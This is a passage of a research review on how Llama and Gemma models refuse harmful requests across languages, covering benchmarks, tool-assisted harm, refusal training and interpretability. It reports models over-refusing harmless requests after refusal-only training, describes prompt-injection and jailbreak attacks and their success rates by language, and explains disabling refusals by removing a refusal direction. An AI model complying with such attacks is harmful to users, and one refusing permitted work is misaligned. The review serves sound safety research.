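Dahir gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, in a test that allowed for unclear answers. Both models refused all 100 requests in English.

| Somali, 100 harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7 | 60 |
| Complied | 12 | 10 |
| Unclear | 81 | 30 |
| Harmful rate (unclear answers left out) | 63% | 14% |

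A two-way classifier that treated every non-refusal as compliance would have scored Llama at 93% and Gemma at 40%. Under Dahir's labels, the compliance rates are 12% and 10%, too close to distinguish the models. Their harmful rates differ clearly, even though Llama gave only 19 clear answers. Llama's 95% interval runs from about 41% to 81%, and Gemma's from 8% to 24%. Gemma's coherent answers were usually refusals, while Llama's were more often attempts to comply.

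However, Llama's attempts were of little use because none was coherent Somali. Gemma was better at refusing, but it was also the only one of the two that gave coherent harmful answers in Somali. A model that learns more Somali without learning to refuse more often could become more dangerous, even if its compliance rate stays the same.

Models refused less often in Somali than in English for every type of harm. Averaged over Dahir's four models, the drop in refusal rate was largest for privacy violations (80 percentage points) and smallest for misinformation (53 points). Each category had only 10 to 20 requests, so the order of the categories is uncertain.

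Dahir also gave every model an English system prompt asking it to be helpful, harmless and honest. He considers the Somali refusal rates conservative in one sense, because the models failed despite being told to be harmless. But an English system prompt may work better with an English request, which would widen the gap between the two languages. He proposes repeating the test with a Somali system prompt and with no system prompt.

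Gemma's tokenizer splits Somali words into slightly fewer pieces than Llama's (2.20 tokens per word against 2.49), and Dahir suggests that this may help the model refuse. The evidence is weak, since Aya-23-8B comes between them at 2.34 and refused least of all.

### Ten African languages

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. For each of a set of scenarios set in the countries where these languages are spoken, they had a language model write two harmless and two harmful requests, so that the setting stayed the same while the intent changed. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how well each answer handled the risk and how good its language was, and converted both ratings to 0–100 scales.

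| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |

These scores cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and an answer can lose points for safety without containing anything dangerous, so they are not refusal rates. Azime and colleagues found many answers that were poor in both safety and language. Llama's score of 8.4 for language suggests that it could barely write in most of these languages, so its low safety score probably reflects a lot of muddled text and some real compliance with harmful requests.

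They use the term "incidental non-assistance" for a common outcome in which the model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Counting such answers as refusals would make a model look safer in Wolof than it is.

The larger Gemma 4 model's safety score is 19 points lower outside English, and the smaller model's is 36 points lower. The larger model also writes the African languages much better. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from the ability to write a proper refusal or the ability to recognise that one is needed, because both probably improve with size. Gemma 4 is also no longer English-centric, by Google's description, so its results are weak evidence about Gemma 2.

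*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) uses another benchmark, which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but tests only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its results can't be applied to Llama or Gemma.

### Refusal and incapacity when a model can look things up

If a model gives no harmful answer in Swahili, it may have refused or it may have failed to understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) partly separates the two by giving the model two chances to refuse. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a web page that would directly help with the request. The model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it fetched the page, it received the content and wrote an answer, which GPT-4o rated for harm.

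In the main experiment, only the request was translated. The page, the system prompt and the tool description stayed in English. The table shows how often each model fetched the page and, when it did, how often its answer was harmful.

| Language of the request | Llama 3.1 8B, fetched | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful if fetched | Llama 3.2 3B, fetched | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful if fetched | Gemma 4 31B, fetched | Gemma 4 31B, harmful if fetched |
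|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 34.1% | 77.2% |
| Chinese | 75.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 30.0% | 47.0% | 77.7% |
| Hindi | 84.1% | 71.7% | 89.5% | 19.3% | 35.5% | 78.1% |
| Igbo | 99.3% | 70.9% | 95.9% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 72.9% |
| Swahili | 96.3% | 73.9% | 98.0% | 10.8% | 39.5% | 72.6% |
| Lao | 100.0% | 60.9% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 85.6% |
| Haitian Creole | 100.0% | 77.0% | 97.6% | 22.9% | 35.4% | 75.8% |

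Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the share of all requests that led to a harmful answer through the tool. For Llama 3.2 3B, this share is 26% in English and 11% in Swahili. The lower share in Swahili is more likely due to the model being unable to produce a useful answer than to greater caution, since it fetched the page for 98% of the Swahili requests and only 64% of the English ones. Greater caution should have led it to fetch fewer pages in Swahili.

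Nawal and colleagues checked this explanation by testing whether models understood the requests and by sorting harmless answers into three kinds. These were refusals on safety grounds, "language deflections" (the model declines because of difficulty with the language), and failures to carry out the task, such as generic or incoherent text. In the four smaller models, the rate of harmful answers fell mainly on requests that the model did not understand.

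In a separate experiment, they required these four models, two Llamas and two Qwens, to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the harmless answers they audited, 40.0% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were deflections or failed attempts. An automated system classified the answers, and the figures combine all four models, so the share for Llama alone could be quite different. Still, the results show that inability to answer can account for about half of the apparently safe answers, even in languages with a lot of text.

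Llama 3.1 8B changed in the other direction. The share of requests that led to a harmful answer rose from about 45% in English to 71% in Swahili and 77% in Haitian Creole. Azime and colleagues gave the same model poor language scores, but weak Swahili protects users much less when a model has a source to copy from. In this experiment, the helpful page was in English and the model was free to answer in English, so it only had to understand enough of the Swahili request to fetch the page and draw on it.

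Gemma 4 31B behaved almost the same whatever the language of the request, except that it fetched more pages for requests in Chinese. After fetching a page, it gave harmful answers about three quarters of the time, including in English, so this safety problem is not a failure to transfer refusal from English to other languages.

Nawal and colleagues also asked eight of their ten models for harmless summaries, to test whether fetching had increased simply because models use tools more readily outside English. The models fetched pages often for harmless requests in every language, but they fetched pages for harmful requests more often outside English, so they were less selective there. The clearest figures are for four commercial models, which fetched pages for about 95% of the harmless requests in both English and Igbo, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3%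 in Igbo.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of Wang and colleagues' English requests but gave harmful answers to about 45% of the English requests here. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because the requests and the judge were different, and 80 of the 296 requests here concerned copyright, which models may treat more leniently than violence. Still, the gap is so large that a model's safety in ordinary chat is a poor guide to its safety with a search tool, even in English.

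Another sign of incapacity is that a model also fails at harmless requests in the same language. Llama almost never gave a helpful answer to Dahir's harmless Somali prompts, so incapacity is enough to explain its failure to assist with harmful ones. Gemma answered the harmless prompts helpfully about a third of the time, and its 60 refusals of harmful requests were recognisable as refusals. Even a recognisable refusal can rest on a misunderstanding. The Telugu annotator in the joint exercise described a model that garbled a person's name and school and then rightly declined to give private information, but about the wrong person. The annotator thought the best answer would often have been to admit not understanding Telugu, but the models almost never did so.

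### Requests that depend on local culture

Translated English requests don't test whether a model recognises harm that depends on local customs or politics. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, collected three kinds of text in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, each with an English version:

- General requests and answers came from existing English safety tests, in translations that human annotators had corrected.
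- Everyday cultural requests came from native speakers, who wrote safe and unsafe prompts on 1,338 local topics.
- Content requests asked a model to write about things people should not do in a particular country, for example by making them sound acceptable.

The researchers asked models to classify these texts as safe or harmful. This measures whether a model recognises harm, which it must do to refuse for the right reason. A model can still recognise harm and comply.

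Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A program ranks the texts by the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" and then moves down the list. At each point k, precision P_k is the share of texts so far that really are harmful, and recall R_k is the share of all harmful texts found so far. The area is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

and a perfect ranking scores 100 when the result is multiplied by 100. A random ranking scores about as much as the percentage of harmful texts in the set.

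| Recognising harmful requests, English / Southeast Asian languages | General | Everyday cultural | Cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8 / 83.8 | 95.1 / 89.4 | 60.3 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7 / 87.0 | 97.7 / 94.8 | 67.5 / 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0 / 88.1 | 96.8 / 94.3 | 67.9 / 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 / 86.7 | 96.8 / 94.2 | 59.5 / 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 |

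On general requests, changing the language lowers these models' scores by between 1.8 and 6.0 points. Larger models lose less than smaller ones of the same generation. Llama 3.3 70B recognises harm in these languages about as well as the older Llama 3.1 70B. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages across all the models tested.

The everyday cultural requests were easier than the general ones. A request can mention a local festival or politician and still be obviously harmful. The content requests were much harder, even in English, where Gemma 3 27B scored 65.8 on them and 89.3 on general requests. The main difficulty is evidently knowing what counts as harmful in a particular country, and translating the request into English doesn't solve it.

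Annotators found these cases difficult too. In Thailand, for example, insulting the royal family is illegal but criticising it is not, and annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe. The researchers labelled a text "sensitive" if its annotators reached no clear majority. They then counted sensitive requests as safe, because a model can answer them carefully, but counted sensitive answers as harmful.

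This choice lowers the scores for content requests, because counting more texts as safe reduces the share of harmful ones and therefore the score a model would get by chance. Part of the drop from the general requests may therefore come from the mix of safe and harmful texts in the set. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because scores were also low for judging answers, where sensitive texts count as harmful. On the cultural answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.9 in English and 63.0 in the other languages.

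Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama in the table, also had a larger language gap when judging answers than when judging requests. On general texts, its score for judging answers fell from 84.1 in English to 71.3, while its score for judging requests fell by 6.0 points. If a developer uses the model to check its own output, it would catch less harm in Thai or Burmese than its English score suggests.

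The pattern is different in Azime and colleagues' African scenarios, where the judge also scored cultural understanding. Llama 3.1 8B got 78.3 when the requests were in English but 32.8 when they were in African languages, and Gemma 4 31B went from 83.2 to 72.0. The scenarios stayed the same, so unfamiliar culture can't explain why the scores fell when the models had to read and write the local languages.

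### Gemma 2 and the type of harm

The joint testing exercise covered five types of harm in up to ten languages. Its scores are anonymous, so we can't tell which are Gemma 2 27B's, but several findings hold for both models and therefore for Gemma.

On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results, and the gap was as small as one point in French. Of 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers, 21 had an acceptable answer only in English and six had no acceptable answer. The unacceptable Farsi answers tended to be mostly safe but include an unsafe detail. In the Cantonese comparison, the models were about as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

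The type of harm made more difference than some of the languages did. Safeguards were strongest against intellectual property violations in most languages and weakest against prompt injection, the use of a prompt to override the model's earlier instructions, for instance to make it reveal a password it should keep secret.

Both models were more vulnerable to these attacks in Japanese than in English. The success rate rose from 26.3% to 63.7% against one model and from 23% to 33% against the other. Whichever of the two was Gemma, its rate rose by at least ten percentage points. In Korean, the two models' answers differed in substance from the English ones in 127 cases. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29.

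Resistance also depended on the method of attack. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attacks that broke up a forbidden word to disguise it, but only about 20% of those that manipulated the output format. Averages over all attacks depend heavily on how many of each kind the test includes. The exercise also put the system's instructions and the attack in a single message, which made it less clear which instructions the model should obey. The results are evidence about how the models handle conflicting instructions, and they don't show that Gemma would answer a plain harmful question more readily in Japanese.

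The models usually did better in English, but not on privacy. English answers scored about 8 points lower on acceptability than answers in the best other language for one model, and 14 points lower for the other. On one set of questions about private information, both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English. The English answers often opened with a warning and then tried to help anyway. Some of the apparent advantage of other languages may again come from the models being less capable in them, since a model can't reveal much about a person it fails to identify.

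Mean scores for a language can also hide large differences between models. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 points apart on the same type of harm, so a result for one would poorly predict the other. Either model may also be a poor guide to how Llama behaves.

### Harmless requests that the models refuse

Gemma 2 9B refused 60% of the harmful Somali prompts and wrongly refused two of Dahir's 50 harmless Somali prompts, or 4%. The two sets of prompts were not matched, but a difference this large is good evidence that Gemma was responding to the harm in the requests rather than refusing everything in Somali.

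Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused none of the 50 harmless prompts, but it also refused only seven of 100 harmful requests and was almost never helpful. The difference between those refusal rates could be due to chance, so Llama's few refusals are weak evidence that it recognised harm in Somali at all. Dahir did not run the harmless prompts in English, so his results don't show whether either model wrongly refuses harmless prompts more often in Somali than in English.

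The evidence from other languages is mixed. In the joint exercise, one of the two models, possibly Gemma, was more conservative about intellectual property in Farsi than in English and often refused harmless questions. The reviewers found that some Malay answers were more cautious than the English ones and others less, with no consistent pattern.

Azime and colleagues tested for a related mistake by asking models to label requests as safe or unsafe. Their harmless and harmful requests share the same scenarios, so a model can't do well just by flagging sensitive topics. The openly available chat models that classified African-language requests poorly mostly marked harmless ones as unsafe. Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that Meta built to filter requests and answers, tended to miss harmful requests instead. An application that combines one of these chat models with Llama Guard could therefore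 refuse harmless requests and still let harmful ones through.

A model that labels a harmless request as unsafe may still answer it in conversation. No large test has yet measured how often Llama or Gemma wrongly refuses matched harmless requests in English and many other languages. Azime and colleagues' paired requests would work for this if someone scored the answers to harmless requests separately, and counted outright refusals and garbled answers separately.

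## Training refusals in several languages

Tests of released chat models can't show where a refusal in German came from, so several teams have done their own refusal training. English safety examples barely changed how Llama 2 responded to harmful requests in other languages, but fewer than 3,000 English examples made a version of Llama 3.1 refuse such requests in eleven languages other than English. The two experiments started from very different models, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

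### Safety data translated into ten languages

Shen and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a public English dataset of requests with better and worse answers. They machine-translated the data into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Khalkha Mongolian). They then used LoRA to tune the model on harmful requests paired with ethical answers in all ten languages. Finally, they trained a reward model on the translated comparisons and used it to train the tuned model further with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

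The table compares the results with Meta's chat model. The columns for harmful answers show the product of the two rates in each language, averaged across languages. This is more exact than multiplying the average rates, and it gives 25 for the base model instead of the earlier estimate of 26.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Harmful answers per 100, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Harmful answers per 100, low-resource |
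|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 33.0% | 25 | 80.4% | 24.8% | 20 |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4% | 37.8% | 22 | 70.6% | 28.2% | 20 |
| Supervised tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 33.8% | 22 | 78.0% | 23.6% | 18 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 90.8% | 32 | 57.0% | 36.8% | 21 |

Supervised tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and by 9.8 in low-resource ones. Meta's tuning lowered it much further in both groups.

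The number of harmful answers changed far less, and in high-resource languages Meta's chat model gave more of them than the base model. In low-resource languages, harmful answers stayed close to 20 per 100 requests whatever the training, while refusals rose from 5 to 8 after supervised tuning and to 16 in Meta's model. The apparent improvement in these languages therefore comes almost entirely from the model refusing where it used to produce irrelevant text.

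Meta's tuning may still have been useful. The base model gave few harmful answers mainly because it seldom answered anything, and a user could probably get more harmful answers by first showing it examples of answered questions. A better baseline would be a Llama 2 model tuned to follow requests without any examples of refusal, but Shen and colleagues had no such model. Their own tuning data contained only safety examples, which they think is why the following rate hardly changed.

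Reinforcement learning made the tuned model worse, erasing 8.6 of the 20 points it had gained in high-resource languages and 7.4 of the 9.8 it had gained in low-resource ones. The reward model was unreliable, picking the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%, so training in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo rewarded answers more or less at random.

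### Training in a single language

Shen and colleagues also tuned the model on English data alone. Its harmful rate in English halved, from 86% to 43%. In the other four high-resource languages the average fell only from 75% to 71%, and in French the rate rose from 70% to 76%. Training on all ten languages brought the average for those four down to 59%. In the low-resource languages, English-only tuning left the harmful rate at about 80%. (The paper prints an average of 81.6%, but its five figures average 79.6%.)

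Refusal evidently transferred badly here, and so did instruction following. The rate of following requests rose from 26% to 45% in English but stayed between 30% and 40% in the other high-resource languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina's Llama 2 models, which were tuned on varied English instructions, learned to follow requests in French and Russian. A model has to treat a French text as a request before it can refuse it, so English refusals might carry over better if they were accompanied by general English instructions, though nobody has tested this on Llama 2.

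Tuning on Kamba, a language of Kenya, didn't lower the harmful rate even in Kamba, where it went from 74% to 75%. LoRA doesn't seem to be why tuning helped so little in low-resource languages. When Shen and colleagues tuned all parameters on the ten-language data instead, the safety results were almost the same, and the model did worse on a test of general ability.

### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

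Shen and colleagues infer that Llama 2 saw too little text in languages like Hausa during pretraining to learn much from the tuning. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, and a gap appeared only after tuning. The tuning data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of examples in Hausa can't explain the gap.

To test this, they repeated the ten-language tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary Llama 2 in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra pretraining may have helped a little in both groups, but the gap they wanted to explain stayed at 13.2 points. They don't say how much of the extra text was in the five low-resource languages, so the test can't rule out their explanation.

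Poor translation is another possible cause. The model that translated the test prompts and answers also translated the training data. If it translated poorly into Kamba, Llama 2 learned from garbled refusals. Results for individual languages differ more than the averages suggest. Ten-language tuning cut the harmful rate in Hausa from 89% to 69%, as large a drop as the average for high-resource languages, but in Kamba only from 74% to 73%. Both languages were presumably very rare in Llama 2's pretraining data.

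Meta's chat model is stronger evidence that tuning can help. It had the same pretraining, yet its harmful rate was about the same in Kamba (44%) as in Chinese (43%), even though Meta probably didn't use Kamba safety data. But the chat model followed only 36% of the Kamba requests, compared with 92% of the Chinese ones. Pretraining probably limits how many requests the model understands, but the experiments don't show that it also stops the model from refusing the ones it understands.

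### Preference training in English

English preference training carried over much better when the aim was to avoid toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several base models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 55.5% to 21.4% for Llama 2 7B and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

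Avoiding toxic words is a different skill from refusing, so these results don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues. A bland or off-topic continuation of a hateful Spanish sentence counts as a success here, but Shen and colleagues would often have called it irrelevant. A model can also write a phishing email without using toxic words. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish their task from refusing malicious requests.

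Their results give some support to the idea that pretraining matters. In mGPT, a small multilingual model that they studied more closely, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least pretraining text among the 17. The reduction in toxicity also correlated (0.73) with how well the model's internal representations could match a sentence to its English translation. But the toxicity classifier covered no low-resource languages, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a language like Hausa.

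Preference training for general answer quality also carries over to other languages, though data in a few more languages helps. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, trained Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 8B on either 50,000 English prompts or 10,000 prompts in each of five languages. In languages with no preference data, the English-trained model beat the original in 46.3% of comparisons, and the five-language model beat it in up to 54.9%. Because some comparisons are ties, a 46.3% win rate can still be an improvement. Many of the rejected answers were machine translations from English, so the non-English data may have helped partly by teaching the model to avoid text that sounds like a stilted translation. The test questions were ordinary, so the gains are only weak evidence about refusal.

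Reward models can also transfer across languages better than Shen and colleagues' results suggest. For *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on 86,000 comparisons, either in English or translated into the test language. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer in comparisons about safety.

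| Language | Trained on English | Trained on the tested language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Italian | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Korean | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Chinese | 82.6% | 81.2% |

Translation errors may have held back the models trained on the tested languages. The English-trained model wasn't always better, either, scoring 54.7% in ordinary Chinese chat against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one. Still, an accuracy above 80% in all four languages suggests that the 63.3% accuracy that Shen and colleagues found in high-resource languages was due more to a weak reward model than to a general barrier between languages. Hong and colleagues didn't test low-resource languages, where the earlier reward model did no better than chance.

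*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on one language can improve a model in another, sometimes more than a reward model trained on the target language does. The paper tested summarisation and open-ended dialogue, so it is an open question whether the approach would train a model to refuse.

### Restoring refusals in Llama 3.1

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from models that follow requests but rarely refuse, the baseline that Shen and colleagues lacked. These were 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Other developers had disabled refusals in both by removing the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The 8B version is a community model called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, so it may differ from Meta's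 chat model in other ways too.

The researchers used language models to write harmful questions in 12 European languages, covering 14 types of harm and styles such as slang and role play. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each question, and a version of it with refusals disabled wrote a harmful answer. After filtering, each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test questions. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO, using different combinations of languages.

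The table shows compliance rates, which the paper calls attack success rates. The six larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The six smaller ones, which the paper calls low-resource, are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
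|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training refusals in English alone isn't enough. Their 70B results support this, since after English-only training the model still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. But the 8B model complied less often after English-only training. Its average compliance rate across the twelve languages was 2.5%, compared with 3.5% after training on the full set, which had twelve times as many examples.

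The smaller model may have done so well partly because it often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, how often it did so fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. If the 8B model switched to English when given a harmful Slovenian request, it could use the refusals it had just learned. Refusing in English is safer than complying, but it is of little use to someone who reads only Slovenian.

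The team also trained a separate 8B model on each language. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, the model trained on English complied with fewer harmful requests than the model trained on that language. In Latvian, for example, compliance was 6.2% after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. The Latvian-trained model still complied with 35.0% of harmful requests in English. Refusals carried over better between related languages. Compliance fell to 1.9% in Portuguese after training on Spanish, and to 2.1% in Spanish after training on Portuguese.

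This transfer is impressive, but the models probably retained much of what they had learned about refusing. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to refuse and to work in several languages, and removing one direction from its internal state doesn't necessarily erase everything it learned about harmful requests. The English examples may have reactivated an existing ability in Latvian. Shen and colleagues had the much harder task of creating the ability from scratch in a base model trained on very little non-English text.

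The training barely affected general knowledge, with average scores on a multilingual exam changing by at most about 0.3 points. The 8B model's writing deteriorated more in the smaller languages. The safety results may look better than they are because the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, and the measure doesn't separate refusals from harmless nonsense. The main results also don't show how many harmless requests the models wrongly refused, even though every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal.

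### The cost of training only on refusals

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) measured wrongful refusals in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The starting model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asian languages.

They turned posts from Singaporean forums into harmful and harmless requests. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the harmful requests, and SEA-Lion's original answers served as bad examples for harmful requests and good examples for harmless ones. They then compared supervised tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO).

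The harmless requests had only one answer each, so the DPO runs, which need pairs, used harmful requests alone. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It measures how much more likely an answer y to a request x has become than it was in a fixed reference model:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Apart from constant weights, training then tries to raise

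$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

where z₀ reflects how far the whole model has moved from the reference and β sets how sharply the value responds. Good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely, with no need for pairs.

| Training of SEA-Lion | Toxic answers to harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
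|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on harmful requests only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The DPO model refused more than two thirds of harmless requests. The choice of data seems to be the main cause, since KTO also led to many wrongful refusals when it used only harmful requests (last row). If every training request is harmful, refusing always lowers the loss, so training doesn't teach the model when to help. A developer could also use harmless requests in DPO by pairing a helpful answer with a needless refusal.

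Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained with DPO on harmful requests alone, so their low compliance rates may come with many wrongful refusals. We can't estimate how many from the Singlish figures, because the models and data were different.

The best combination, supervised tuning followed by KTO, cut the share of toxic answers from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. But the paper's summary gives the reduction as 99%, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, repeats that figure. The 99% seems to come from confusing toxicity with the refusal rate, which was 99.6%. If the 8.7% and 99.6% rates are both correct, the toxicity classifier also flagged many refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the request.

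The safety training in Singlish also reduced toxic answers on a standard English test of toxic statements about minorities, from 19.5% to 5.9%. But Singlish shares so much with English that this result is weak evidence about languages like Hausa or Latvian.

### What Meta and Google did

Shen and colleagues point out that Meta didn't disclose which languages the safety data for Llama 2-Chat covered. Lim and colleagues, citing Meta's report, say that non-English text made up only 3% of the supervised tuning data for the Llama 3.1 models. That 3% includes all kinds of instructions, so it doesn't show how many of the examples were refusals.

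Google tuned the first Gemma models only on English data, so a German refusal from them is better evidence of transfer than one from Llama. For Llama 3.1, a Latvian refusal is more likely to come from transfer than a German one, since Latvian isn't one of its supported languages. On Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, Meta's 8B chat model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests in German and 34.6% in Latvian. After they retrained the model only on English data, the Latvian rate was 6.2%. Meta may therefore have been able to improve Latvian refusals without Latvian data, but whether this is an improvement overall depends on how many harmless requests the retrained model refuses.

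### Comparing the methods

The experiments used different models, tests and definitions of harm, so the sizes of the changes in different rows of this table can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | Training data | Change in languages without training data | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning of base Llama 2 7B, Shen and colleagues | English safety examples | Harmful rate from 75% to 71% in four high-resource languages, almost none in five low-resource ones | Not reported |
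| DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with refusals disabled, Krasnodębska and colleagues | 2,889 English pairs, all harmful requests | Compliance from 58% to 2.7% in 11 languages | Not in the main results |
| The same, on Llama 3.1 70B | 2,889 English pairs, all harmful requests | Compliance from 67% to 5.6% in 11 languages | Not in the main results |
| DPO on SEA-Lion, Lim and colleagues | Singlish, harmful requests only | Toxic answers in standard English from 19.5% to 6.1% | 69.4% |
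| Supervised tuning, then KTO, on SEA-Lion | Singlish, half of the requests harmless | Toxic answers in standard English from 19.5% to 5.9% | 1.0% |

If a model already follows requests in the target languages, its developer can reasonably start with a few thousand English examples, half of them harmless, then test each language and add examples in any language where the model still complies with harmful requests. The 70B results suggest that Slovenian and Slovak would need their own data. If a model barely understands Kamba, translating refusals into it is unlikely to be worth the effort until the model has learned more of the language.

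The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes methods that need less data in the target language. One adds a training penalty that makes a model's representations of different languages more consistent, and it requires no answers in the target languages. Another edits a small set of weights in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 by direct calculation and reduces successful attacks in low-resource languages. A third trains models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this training raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points because some refusals were ambiguous.

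The review also reports that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new examples are harmless. Anyone who adds a language to a chat model should therefore retest its refusals in the languages it already handled, including English.

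## Why a refusal carries over or fails inside the model

Training on English refusal examples carried over to Latvian in one experiment but barely affected responses in French in another. To find out why, researchers have examined the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing its answer. If a harmful German request produces nearly the same numbers as its English version, a refusal learned in English should carry over to German.

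### English-like states in Llama 2

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer adds something to that list. After the last layer, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied this last conversion to the earlier layers too, a technique known as the logit lens. If h_j is the state after layer j and u_t is the vector that the model has learned for token t, the probability of t at that layer is

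$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t \cdot h_j}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s \cdot h_j}}$$

The researchers prompted Llama 2 with text that had only one sensible next word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word "fleur" (flower), so the next token should be the Chinese word for flower. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. They ran the tests in Chinese, German, French and Russian.

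The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, the first 40 layers gave nearly all tokens a similar probability. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, and the Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The smaller models showed a similar pattern.

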